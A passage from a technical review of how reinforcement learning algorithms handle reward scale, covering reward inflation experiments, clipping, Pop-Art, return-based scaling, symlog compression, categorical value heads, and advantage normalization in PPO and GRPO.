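Lee and colleagues let the multiplier grow during training, by 2% every 100,000 steps in their main experiments. The agent trains on samples from a replay buffer, which stores its last million transitions. Each stored reward keeps the multiplier it had when the agent received it. Lee and colleagues measured performance in the original rewards.

The first test used DQN, a Q-learning algorithm with a neural network, on 30 Atari games, with eight runs of 10 million steps per game. DQN reduces each reward to −1, 0 or 1, and the inflation was applied after this step, making rewards 7.2 times larger by the end of training than at the start. The mean human-normalized score, on which random play is 0 and a human player is 100, rose from 219.5 to 244.8. Average scores rose in 27 of the 30 games. In Demon Attack, the average rose from 32,572 to 50,007. In Private Eye, it fell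 from 621 to 63, though scores varied widely between runs.

On eight tasks in the MuJoCo robot simulator, they trained SAC with ten runs of 3 million steps per task, over which 2% inflation multiplies rewards by 1.8. The scores below set the worst method in the comparison at 0 and the best at 100 on each task, then average over the tasks:

| Change per 100,000 steps | Normalized score |
|---|---|
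| Rewards −2% | 36.8 |
| None | 68.6 |
| Rewards +1% | 79.8 |
| Rewards +2% | 81.3 |
| Rewards +3% | 71.5 |
| Rewards +5% | 71.5 |
| Rewards +10% | 46.6 |
| Rewards at an adaptive rate, aiming for +2% | 92.8 |
| Learning rates +2%, rewards constant | 59.2 |

The adaptive version lowers the inflation rate when the gradient rises above its recent average and raises the rate when the gradient falls below that average. On Atari, the adaptive version scored 247.2, about as well as the fixed rate.

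This kind of score magnifies small differences. 2% inflation raised raw returns by 16% on Walker2d and 2% on HalfCheetah, and lowered them by 9% on Ant. With TD3, a successor to DDPG that has no entropy bonus, final returns rose slightly on six tasks and fell on two. The largest change relative to the spread between runs was a 5% drop on Ant.

Inflation can't continue indefinitely, since at 2% the rewards would be about 400 million times larger after 100 million steps. Once it stops, the old rewards eventually leave the buffer, and the learner is left with an ordinary task whose rewards are multiplied by a constant.

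### Why inflation might help

Lee and colleagues' most developed explanation is that inflation gives recent experience more weight. With a buffer of a million transitions and 2% inflation, the newest rewards are 22% larger than the oldest. Weighting recent experience more can also help without inflation. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the newest data's share of the gradient falls as $1/k$ after $k$ episodes if the buffer keeps growing, and reports that sampling recent transitions more often improved several algorithms. When Lee and colleagues kept rewards constant and sampled recent transitions more often at a matching rate, SAC scored 76.8. They call this gain marginal, but it is about two thirds of the gain from inflation.

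They also tested Q-learning with a table that started at zero, on a slippery eight-by-eight grid with holes. Doubling the rewards every 100,000 steps raised the success rate from 48% to 58%, averaged over 32 runs. Multiplying all rewards by a constant has no effect on this learner, so the gain must come from the change in scale over time. The inflation rates that worked for neural networks had no detectable effect here, and the success rate with 1% inflation was also 48%.

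A better explanation than recency within the buffer is that inflation makes the learner gradually forget any table entry it doesn't refresh. If $I$ is the current multiplier, dividing every entry by $I$ doesn't change which action looks best. On this scale new rewards have a constant size, but every entry shrinks a little on each step. Recency is probably not the main cause because the buffer held only 10,000 transitions. Even when rewards doubled every 100,000 steps, the newest were just 7% larger than the oldest.

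Such forgetting can help when old estimates are wrong, but it can also erase good ones. Lee and colleagues built a grid with an easily reached goal worth 0.25 and a distant one worth 1. Without inflation, 19% of runs ended up preferring the nearer goal. With 50% inflation per 100,000 steps, 94% did. At that rate, an estimate that the learner doesn't refresh loses three quarters of its relative size in about 340,000 steps, which is enough to cancel the distant goal's fourfold advantage. Exploring for longer reduced the 94% to 59%.

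Higher inflation rates also tended to reduce the share of dormant units, which always output zero, but this doesn't seem to explain inflation's effect on performance. At 2% inflation, the share fell most on Ant, from 54% to 38%, yet Ant's return fell too. On Hopper, the return improved even though the share rose from 45% to 50%. The 10% rate left fewer dormant units than 2% on most tasks but gave much worse results. Methods that reset or revive units reduced the share far more, without consistently improving performance.

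The timing doesn't fit well either. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that networks lose most of their ability to learn very early in training. After 300,000 steps, 2% inflation has raised rewards by only 6%. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, agents had to switch from running forward to backward, and those with inflation recovered faster. This may show that the network had stayed adaptable, but giving recent rewards more weight would have the same effect, since the older rewards in the buffer were for running forward.

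Lee and colleagues also suggest that growing gradients keep the updates from becoming too small. But all their networks used Adam, which largely cancels such slow growth. Adam's steps stay about the same length while the value estimates have to grow, so each step becomes smaller relative to the estimates. For a linear function trained with Adam, multiplying the rewards by $c$ has almost the same effect as dividing the learning rate by $c$. Inflation may therefore work partly like a slowly falling learning rate. This would fit the harm from deflation and from rising learning rates, but the experiments didn't include a falling learning rate for comparison.

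SAC's temperature is unlikely to be the main cause. It has to rise by 2% every 100,000 steps to keep pace with the rewards, and automatic tuning can make that change in under a hundred updates. DQN also gained, and it has no temperature. Lee and colleagues suggest that the temperature may explain part of the difference between SAC and TD3, but those two algorithms also explore differently.

No experiment used a larger, constant multiplier. The multiplier averages about 1.4 over a SAC run with 2% inflation and about 3.2 over an Atari run. Runs with the multiplier fixed at those values would show how much of the gain comes from larger rewards and how much from their growth.

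## Methods that normalize, clip or compress rewards and value targets

A designer who knows the reward multiplier can compensate for it by hand, but on a new task nobody knows in advance how large the returns will be, and they change as the agent improves. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (*Return-based Scaling*, 2021) trained an agent with the same settings on each of 57 Atari games and recorded its average loss, which grows with the square of its errors. The average was below 0.01 in a few games and above 10,000 in a few others. Several methods try to bring such tasks to a common scale without tuning for each task.

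### Clipping rewards

Reward clipping replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. DQN uses it so that one learning rate works for all the Atari games. It has no effect in Pong, where each point gives a reward of 1 or −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, 2016).

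If every nonzero reward has a size of at least 1, clipping keeps only the signs, so multiplying the rewards by 10 first does not change the result. But multiplying them by a small number such as $c = 0.001$ can change it. The ghost's reward still becomes 1, but a reward of 10 points becomes 0.01 instead of 1.

Clipping rewards to a maximum of 1 changes the task. If action A gives a reward of 10 and action B gives 5, both give 1 after clipping, and the agent has no reason to prefer A. When no rewards are negative, the agent learns to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. Dann and Thangarajah (2021) note in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* that in Bowling, a strike looks no better to the agent than knocking down one pin.

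Clipping gave the highest mean score on Atari when Schaul and colleagues compared several methods on an agent with one value estimate. In Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, agents trained on clipped rewards earned more of the original points than agents trained directly on those points. Collecting many rewards is a good strategy in many of these games.

Clipping also leaves large differences in the size of returns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a clipped reward on every step gives a return of up to 100, while a single reward at the end gives at most 1.

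### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as a way to learn from the original rewards. The network predicts a normalized value $n(s)$, and the learner converts it into ordinary units:

$$V(s) = \sigma\,n(s) + \mu, \qquad n(s) = w \cdot h(s) + b,$$

where $h(s)$ is the output of the last hidden layer. The numbers $\mu$ and $\sigma$ track the mean and standard deviation of the value targets. For each new target $Y$, the learner updates two running averages with a small step $\kappa$:

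$$\mu' = (1-\kappa)\mu + \kappa Y, \qquad \nu' = (1-\kappa)\nu + \kappa Y^2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}.$$

On its own, this would change every prediction whenever $\mu$ or $\sigma$ changed. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer to cancel the change:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

Suppose $\sigma = 1$, $\mu = 0$, $w = 2$, $b = 2$ and $h = 4$, so the prediction is $\sigma(wh + b) + \mu = 10$. If the statistics change to $\sigma' = 5$ and $\mu' = 20$, the weight and bias become $w' = 0.4$ and $b' = -3.6$. The normalized prediction is now $-2$, and the unnormalized prediction is still $5 \times (-2) + 20 = 10$. After this adjustment, the learner takes a gradient step toward the normalized target $(Y - \mu')/\sigma'$.

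With plain gradient steps, Pop-Art has the same effect as dividing the hidden layers' updates by $\sigma^2$ and leaving the last layer's updates unchanged. This matches the exact compensation for a network with a linear last layer, except that Pop-Art estimates the scale from data.

The statistics include the new target before the gradient step, so the absolute value of a normalized target can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-\kappa)/\kappa}$, however large the original target is. At $\kappa = 0.0001$, this limit is about 100.

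The statistics adapt much faster to larger targets than to smaller ones. If $\sigma = 1$, $\mu = 0$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, a single target of 1,000 raises $\sigma$ to about 32. If the targets shrink to about 0.001 instead, $\sigma^2$ has to fall by a factor of a million, which takes about 14,000 updates.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, extended the method to agents with a separate policy, dividing the advantages in the policy update by $\sigma$ too. They trained one network to play all 57 Atari games, with separate statistics for each game. They did the same for 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. The Atari scores are medians and the Lab scores are means, with human performance at 100%:

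| Tasks | Without Pop-Art | With Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DeepMind Lab, test levels | 58.4% | 72.8% |

Without normalization, games with large rewards dominated the shared network, and the median score was close to that of random play. When rewards were clipped, Pop-Art nearly doubled the score, probably because it evens out the remaining differences in how often rewards arrive.

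### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues leave the targets alone and divide each TD error by a number $\sigma$, with

$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{V}[R] + \mathrm{V}[\gamma]\,\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

Here $\mathrm{V}$ means variance, $R$ is a reward and $G$ is a return. The discount factor $\gamma$ has a variance because it is counted as zero on the last step of an episode, when there are no future rewards to discount. If episodes are long, with $T$ steps each, and $\gamma$ is close to 1 on all other steps, its variance is about $1/T$.

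The formula approximates the variance of the TD error early in training. They rewrite the error as

$$\delta = R + \gamma(V' - V) - (1-\gamma)V,$$

where $V'$ is the value estimate of the next state. Then they treat the three parts as independent, substitute returns for value estimates and drop the terms that are usually small. On most steps $1-\gamma$ is small, so the last part hardly matters. On the final step $\gamma = 0$, and the error includes the whole of $V$. The second term of the formula accounts for these rare, large errors.

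Simpler choices of scale fail on easily constructed cases. The table shows undiscounted episodes of 100 steps:

| Rewards | Standard deviation of rewards | Standard deviation of returns | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every step | 0 | 29 | 5.8 |
| Chosen so that the same returns occur in random order | 41 | 29 | 42 |
| 1 on the last step only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards fails in the first row, even though the agent has to learn values up to 100. The standard deviation of the returns is the same in the first row, where the value falls by 1 per step, as in the second, where it jumps by dozens, and it is zero in the last row. Dividing by the time horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ usually scales down too much, because typical errors grow more slowly with the horizon than the largest possible errors do, and here the horizon is infinite.

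The formula doesn't account for a constant offset in the rewards when a task never ends. The discount factor doesn't vary in such a task, so $\sigma$ depends only on the variance of the rewards.

On Atari, return-based scaling brought the losses of all 57 games into a narrow band, but it made no meaningful difference to the scores of an agent with one value estimate. Schaul and colleagues attribute this mainly to Adam, which already rescales the updates. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient steps, the agent did about as badly as random play at every learning rate they tried.

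They also trained a network with ten value estimates, one for each combination of five discount factors from 0 to 1 with either clipped or original rewards. Here return-based scaling led to much higher scores, because Adam can't correct the balance between losses that share a network. Pop-Art did almost as well on some measures but had a much lower median score. Each version had only one run per game, so the results for single games are uncertain.

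### Rewards, targets, errors or gradients

In a simple learner, scaling the errors often has much the same effect as scaling the gradients, but the order of operations matters once the learner limits or rescales its updates. Suppose an error is 100, the right scale is 100, and the learner clips errors to the range from −1 to 1. Dividing the error by the scale before clipping gives 1. Clipping first and then dividing the gradient by the scale gives 0.01, the same result as for an error of 50.

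The table compares four places to divide by $c$ after someone has multiplied the rewards by $c$:

| Quantity divided by $c$ | Estimates in the new reward units | Distance the network's output must cover | Error clipping depends on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | No | Unchanged | No |
| Target, as in Pop-Art | Yes | Unchanged | No |
| TD error | Yes | × $c$ | No |
| Gradient | Yes | × $c$ | Yes |

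Dividing the rewards by a fixed number restores the original task exactly. If the number changes during training, the old value estimates are in the wrong units. Pop-Art avoids this by rescaling its network's last layer. Schaul and colleagues prefer to scale the errors, because this keeps the estimates in their original units and the scaling is still applied before most of the learner's other components.

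Dividing errors by the reward scale $c$ can make a learner sensitive to that scale when it wasn't before. A tabular learner with $\eta = 0.1$ closes 10% of the gap to its target on each update, whatever the value of $c$. If it divides its errors by $c$, it closes only 0.1% of the gap at $c = 100$, and at $c = 0.01$ it overshoots and diverges. A network trained with Adam takes steps of a fixed length, so it takes longer to reach large values whether or not its errors are scaled.

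In the Atari game Skiing, the agent receives a large negative reward on every step, and its average value estimate took up to 500 million frames to become accurate. When Schaul and colleagues started the network's output at the average return instead of zero, the estimates became accurate much sooner, and the agent passed human performance in under 2 billion frames.

*Muesli* (2021) describes a policy update that clips advantages instead of rewards, so the value estimates still reflect the original task. On two Atari games, multiplying the advantages by anything from 0.001 to 1,000 hardly affected performance with this update, whereas performance without clipping fell quickly as the advantages grew. Clipping can't enlarge updates that are too small, so the full algorithm also normalizes the advantages.

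### Compressing the targets

A compressing function shrinks large values more than small ones. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, applied one to the value targets of a Q-learning agent:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\big) + \epsilon x.$$

The network learns compressed Q-values. To form a target, the agent converts the next state's estimate back to ordinary units, adds the reward and compresses the sum. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use a stronger function called symlog in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience:

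$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1).$$

| Original value | $h$ with $\epsilon = 0.001$ | symlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 109 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 13.8 |

Neither function makes a learner scale-invariant. Multiplying a value well above 1 by 1,000 adds about 6.9 to its symlog, a change a network can learn easily. But symlog leaves values well below 1 almost unchanged, so rewards 1,000 times smaller still give targets 1,000 times smaller.

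Both functions are increasing, so they preserve the order of guaranteed returns. They may not preserve the order of average returns, for the same reason that taking square roots of rewards can reverse a choice. If a state leads to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability, the average symlog is 2.3, which converts back to a value of 9 instead of the true average of 50.

Pohlen and colleagues proved that their updates converge in the tabular case if $\gamma$ is small enough. The limit depends on the maximum slopes of $h$ and its inverse, and with $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\gamma$ must be below 0.002. Their agent used $\gamma = 0.999$, which the proof doesn't cover, and still beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. It also learned from human demonstrations, so the result can't be attributed to compression alone.

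### Categorical value heads

A categorical value head treats value estimation as classification. The network assigns probabilities $p_j$ to a fixed set of values called bins, and its estimate is their probability-weighted average. The learner splits each target between the bins on either side of it, a method called two-hot encoding. With bins at 0, 10 and 100, a target of 50 puts a weight of about 0.56 on 10 and 0.44 on 100, so that the weighted average is 50.

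The network learns to match these weights $w_j$ by minimizing the cross-entropy $-\sum_j w_j \ln p_j$. The gradient with respect to the logit for bin $j$ is $p_j - w_j$, which lies between −1 and 1 whether the target is 1 or a million.

DreamerV3 spaces its bins exponentially, from about −485 million to 485 million. Because it averages the bins in original units, an equal chance of 0 or 100 gives the correct value of 50. Some other agents compress the target first, use evenly spaced bins and convert the average back, which causes the same error as in the previous example.

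The main weakness is in representing values near zero. With 255 bins, the smallest positive bin is at 0.17. A value of 0.001 puts only 0.6% of the weight on that bin, so the network has to learn a very slight difference in probabilities.

### DreamerV3's methods in another algorithm

DreamerV3 also normalizes the returns in its policy update. It computes the range $S$ between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each batch, smooths it over time and divides the advantages by $\max(1, S)$. This allows it to use the same entropy bonus weight, 0.0003, on every task.

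This restores invariance only for large returns. If $S = 1$ and rewards grow by a factor of 1,000, $S$ grows by the same factor and the advantages keep their size. If rewards instead shrink by a factor of 1,000, the divisor stays at 1, and the entropy bonus counts for 1,000 times as much relative to reward. Hafner and colleagues chose the lower limit to avoid magnifying small errors in the agent's estimates when it had found hardly any reward.

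DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Removing any one of its stabilizing techniques lowered its average score on 14 tasks. Changing how it trains its model of the environment lowered the score most, followed by removing return normalization and then removing the categorical heads.

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added these techniques to PPO in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. They tested them on 57 Atari games, with top scores from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, and on 35 simulated control tasks with returns between 0 and 1,000. With clipped Atari rewards, PPO did about equally well with and without the techniques. With the original Atari rewards, the techniques greatly improved PPO, recovering most of the performance it had with clipping. On the control tasks, they made PPO worse.

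Most of that gain came from symlog. A likely reason is that the PPO implementation clips the joint gradient of the policy and value losses to a norm of 0.5, so huge value errors shrink the policy's share of the gradient.

Two-hot encoding hurt PPO even when combined with symlog. Without symlog, the bins had to cover −15,000 to 15,000 on all the Atari games with original rewards, which made them very coarse for games with small scores. Sullivan and colleagues also used evenly spaced bins and converted back after averaging, so they didn't test the exponentially spaced version. They caution that the techniques may still help DreamerV3, which learns differently. Compression helps PPO mainly when nothing else has already brought the rewards to a moderate size.

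### Pop-Art and a discovered rule on Catch

*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) varied the reward multiplier on Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a ball. One of the learners was Disco103, an update rule found by automated search. In Disco103, a neural network with fixed weights takes in the agent's experience and outputs targets for the agent's updates. The network also has a recurrent state, numbers that carry over from one update to the next.

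The table gives average scores over 12 runs, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. In one version of Disco103, Luo reset the state to zero after every update. In another, the state worked normally but Luo froze the rule's running averages after the first update.

| Multiplier | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art | Disco103 | Disco103, state reset | Disco103, averages frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
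| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.976 | 0.176 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Pop-Art prevented A2C from failing with large rewards but not with small ones. Luo didn't isolate the cause, but the entropy bonus's weight of 0.01 is enough to explain why plain A2C failed at $c = 0.001$. With that $c$, winning and losing differ by only 0.002, so the bonus would keep the odds between any two actions below $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2 to 1. Pop-Art could correct this by dividing the advantages by a small enough $\sigma$, but if $\sigma$ starts at 1 and $\kappa = 0.001$, it is still about 0.37 after the 2,000 updates in these runs.

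Disco103 scored at least 0.8 across six orders of magnitude of reward scale with its recurrent state, and across three without it. The state seems to store information about the size of the rewards. Luo copied states from trained agents into new ones that learned at $c = 0.001$. When the copied state was held fixed, the new agent scored 0.93 with a state from an agent trained at the same scale and 0.02 with one from an agent trained at $c = 1{,}000$. When the new agent could keep updating the mismatched state, it scored 0.53.

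The lower end of the six-orders-of-magnitude range is uncertain, because Disco103 averaged 0.68 at $c = 0.001$ in a separate set of 12 ordinary runs on different hardware, which would miss the threshold. On a longer version of Catch, it covered three orders of magnitude with the state and two without it. On a small version of Breakout, it kept most of its performance for $c$ from 0.01 to 100, even without the state.

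### When rewards are rare or change size

Running statistics are least reliable when rewards are rare. If an agent has seen almost no reward, the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it turns tiny errors into large updates. Percentiles can instead miss rare rewards. If only 3% of returns in each batch differ from zero, the 5th and 95th percentiles are both zero, so DreamerV3's divisor stays at 1 and a return of 1,000 enters the policy update without being scaled down.

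Scaling by recent TD errors is risky even when rewards are common. As the estimates improve, the errors shrink, so dividing by them magnifies the remaining noise. Schaul and colleagues showed this with a linear function that only had to learn to output zero. Error-based scaling sped up learning at first, but then the error jumped by a factor of 1,000, and this cycle kept repeating.

Normalization statistics also have to adapt at the right speed. In Sullivan and colleagues' control tasks, PPO's returns could fall to zero when the percentile average changed too quickly, so they made it update more slowly. In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter resets at a million points, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's scale then jumped and its performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling, which uses statistics from the whole of training, stayed stable. The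 test may have disadvantaged Pop-Art, because Schaul and colleagues capped its $\sigma$ at 1,000. With that cap, the reset can produce a normalized target of about −1,000, although the usual bound on the target's magnitude is 32 at their $\kappa$ of 0.001.

A lasting increase in reward size causes a different problem. Dann and Thangarajah's game Ponglantis starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored 10 points. An agent using Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase. When it reached Atlantis, $\sigma$ grew and the differences that mattered in Pong almost vanished. An agent using Pohlen and colleagues' compression got somewhat further. Both agents essentially failed at a version of Pong in which the reward doubles with each point the player scores.

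Dividing every reward by the same number can't fix this, because the ratio between large and small errors stays the same. Dann and Thangarajah instead split each reward into parts between −1 and 1, with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, since $1 + 2 + 4 \times 0.875 = 6.5$. The network learns a separate Q-value for each part, and the agent adds them up with the same weights to choose an action. The training loss can then give large and small rewards similar influence. This agent got much further in both games. On six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both alternatives in three and lost to one of them in a fourth.

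### Can a learner be fully scale-invariant?

A simple way to make a learner fully invariant to reward scale is to divide every reward by the size of the first nonzero reward it receives, as the 2014 paper on optimistic initialization proposed. Earlier rewards are zero for every $c$, and $c$ cancels out of the later ratios. With the same random draws, the learner therefore receives exactly the same numbers for every $c$, so even a neural network with Adam and an entropy bonus passes through the same policies. But the divisor depends on which nonzero reward happens to come first. If that reward is 1 and typical ones are 1,000, the learner faces all the problems of large rewards.

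The more elaborate methods use a better unit but usually include a constant that doesn't scale with the rewards. DreamerV3 never divides by less than 1, return-based scaling never divides by less than about 0.01, and Pop-Art starts with $\sigma = 1$. These constants protect the learner from noise, but they also make it treat very small rewards differently than larger ones. A fully scale-invariant learner can't use size alone to distinguish a noisy difference of 0.001 from a real reward in small units.

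Some proofs of exact invariance cover only part of the learner. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves invariance for policy gradients that standardize the returns in each round of training, even if $c$ changes between rounds. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) proves it for a policy update that divides by the average size of the advantages, but the proof starts from optimal value estimates and doesn't cover how a network learns them.

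Tree search can be exactly invariant to reward scale without relying on the first reward. A common method, UCT, adds an exploration bonus to each action's average return, so multiplying the rewards by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the bonus by $c$. *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* (2025) sets the size of the bonus from a standard deviation over the whole search, which cancels $c$. This version also performed best overall in a comparison on two-player games. The approach may suit search better than learning, because search can simulate many returns before choosing an action.

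## Dividing advantages by their standard deviation

Pop-Art divides a policy's advantages by the standard deviation of the value targets. A simpler method divides the advantages by their own standard deviation. Many implementations of PPO do this for each minibatch, the set of samples used for one gradient step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on problems with checkable answers, does it for each prompt.

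### One divisor for each minibatch

The PPO learner replaces each estimated advantage $A_i$ in a minibatch with

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \bar{A}}{s + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{A}$ and $s$ are the minibatch's mean and standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that, like Adam's, prevents division by zero. Multiplying every advantage by $c$ again has the same effect as dividing $\epsilon$ by $c$, so the multiplier cancels as long as $cs$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. With $s = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, rewards a thousand times smaller shrink the normalized advantages by only 0.2%. Rewards a million times smaller cut them to a third.

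An entropy bonus added outside the advantages is now weighed against numbers of typical size 1, whatever the unit of reward. At a temperature of 0.01, one nat of entropy counts as much as a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is $0.01s$ in the original units. In the choice between A and B, $s$ is about $c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or $0.5c$ when the policy picks A half the time and $0.1c$ when it picks A 99% of the time. The bonus therefore shrinks, in units of reward, as the policy comes to pick one option almost every time.

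Dividing by the standard deviation often makes little difference. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare design choices. Normalizing advantages in each minibatch barely affected performance, probably because Adam already cancels a constant factor in the policy's gradient. Normalizing the value function mattered much more. It was crucial on two robots, helped slightly on two others and clearly hurt performance on the fifth.

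### One divisor for each prompt

GRPO has no value network. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the learner compares their rewards with one another:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage. The multiplier $c$ cancels as before, but each prompt now has its own divisor, so the division also changes the prompts' relative weights.

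If an answer earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the model is right with probability $p$, then $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 1% or 99%. In a group of eight answers, the advantages are:

| Right answers | $\sigma$ | Right answer, undivided | Wrong answer, undivided | Right answer, divided | Wrong answer, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
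| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evenly split prompts get larger advantages on average than very easy or very hard ones, and dividing by the standard deviation narrows that gap without reversing it. With the division, the average size of an advantage is 1 in a group of eight answers split 4–4 and 0.66 in one split 7–1. Without it, the averages are 0.5 and 0.22. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting the larger advantages, but that is true only of the one answer in a 7–1 group whose reward differs from the rest.

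When groups are large, the average gradient for a prompt with success rate $p$ is $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that this is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so training maximizes that function instead of the success rate. Going from 1% to 2% on one prompt increases the function by 0.083, while going from 50% to 51% on another increases it by 0.020. Without the division, the two improvements would count equally.

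### A KL penalty that varies by prompt

Suppose the learner also subtracts a KL penalty, outside the advantages. For one prompt with expected reward $J$, the average gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla J}{\sigma} - \beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(\nabla J - \beta\sigma\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}\big).$$

The step has the same direction as one computed with the undivided reward and a KL coefficient of $\beta\sigma$, but it is $1/\sigma$ times as long. This effective coefficient is half of $\beta$ at a 50% success rate and a tenth of $\beta$ at 1%, so a prompt with rare successes gets both larger updates and a weaker penalty. If the rewards grow by a factor of $c$, $\sigma$ and the effective coefficient grow by the same factor.

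The equivalence holds for each step but not for a whole run, because $\sigma$ changes with the policy. Take a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 1% of the time. With the undivided reward, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With the division, a learner that starts at the reference and takes small steps along the average gradient ends up with these success rates:

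| $\beta$ | Undivided reward | Divided, very large groups | Divided, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 38% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 22% | Approaches 100% | 98% |

In the first row, with very large groups, the learner stops at a 38% success rate because $\sigma$ is 0.49 there, and 38% is the optimum for the undivided reward at a coefficient of $0.5 \times 0.49$. Below $\beta = 0.40$ there is no such stopping point, because the penalty weakens again as the success rate moves past 50% and never becomes strong enough to offset the reward.

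Dividing by $\sigma$ has a less extreme effect in groups of eight, because a group's $\sigma$ is either 0 or at least 0.33. At a true success rate of 1%, 92% of these groups contain no right answer, and the rest almost always contain exactly one. In a group with one right answer, dividing by $\sigma$ multiplies each advantage by about 3, while dividing by the true standard deviation would multiply it by about 10.

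None of this applies if the learner subtracts the penalty from each reward before it normalizes. The division then rescales reward and penalty together.

### Dr. GRPO and the case against dividing

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions as a bias. Its version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), leaves out the division by the standard deviation and uses $r_i - \bar{r}$ as the advantage.

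Murphy shows that this advantage equals $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between the reward and the average of the *other* answers' rewards. An average that excludes the answer itself is a valid baseline, so each prompt's average gradient is correct apart from that factor. The factor is the same for every prompt (7/8 in groups of eight), so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. However, the advantage again depends on $c$, so if the rewards grow, $\beta$ has to grow with them.

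The average gradient is correct only if it includes the groups that produce no update. Within the groups that do produce one, the advantages are biased, whether or not they are divided by $\sigma$. On a prompt with a 99% success rate, the true advantage of a right answer is 0.01. But a group of eight answers produces an update only if at least one is wrong, and in such a group a right answer's advantage is at least 0.125. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by $\sigma$ rescales this kind of error without removing it.

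Liu and colleagues also removed a second source of bias in GRPO, the division of each answer's loss by its length, which dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers. Comparing their full algorithm with GRPO therefore tests both changes at once. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports a test of the standard deviation alone. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to express its uncertainty faithfully, and not dividing by the standard deviation raised its score by 0.06 on average across tasks. That is a fair amount, given that two earlier methods scored 0.66 and 0.67 overall, but it comes from one model and one kind of task.

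The bias can be modest. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracks 901 prompts through five training runs with groups of eight. Among the groups that produced an update, $1/\sigma$ averaged 2.84 for the hardest prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. The hardest prompts lost far more influence because so many of their groups contained no right answer, which changing the divisor cannot fix.

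### Division as an adaptive step size

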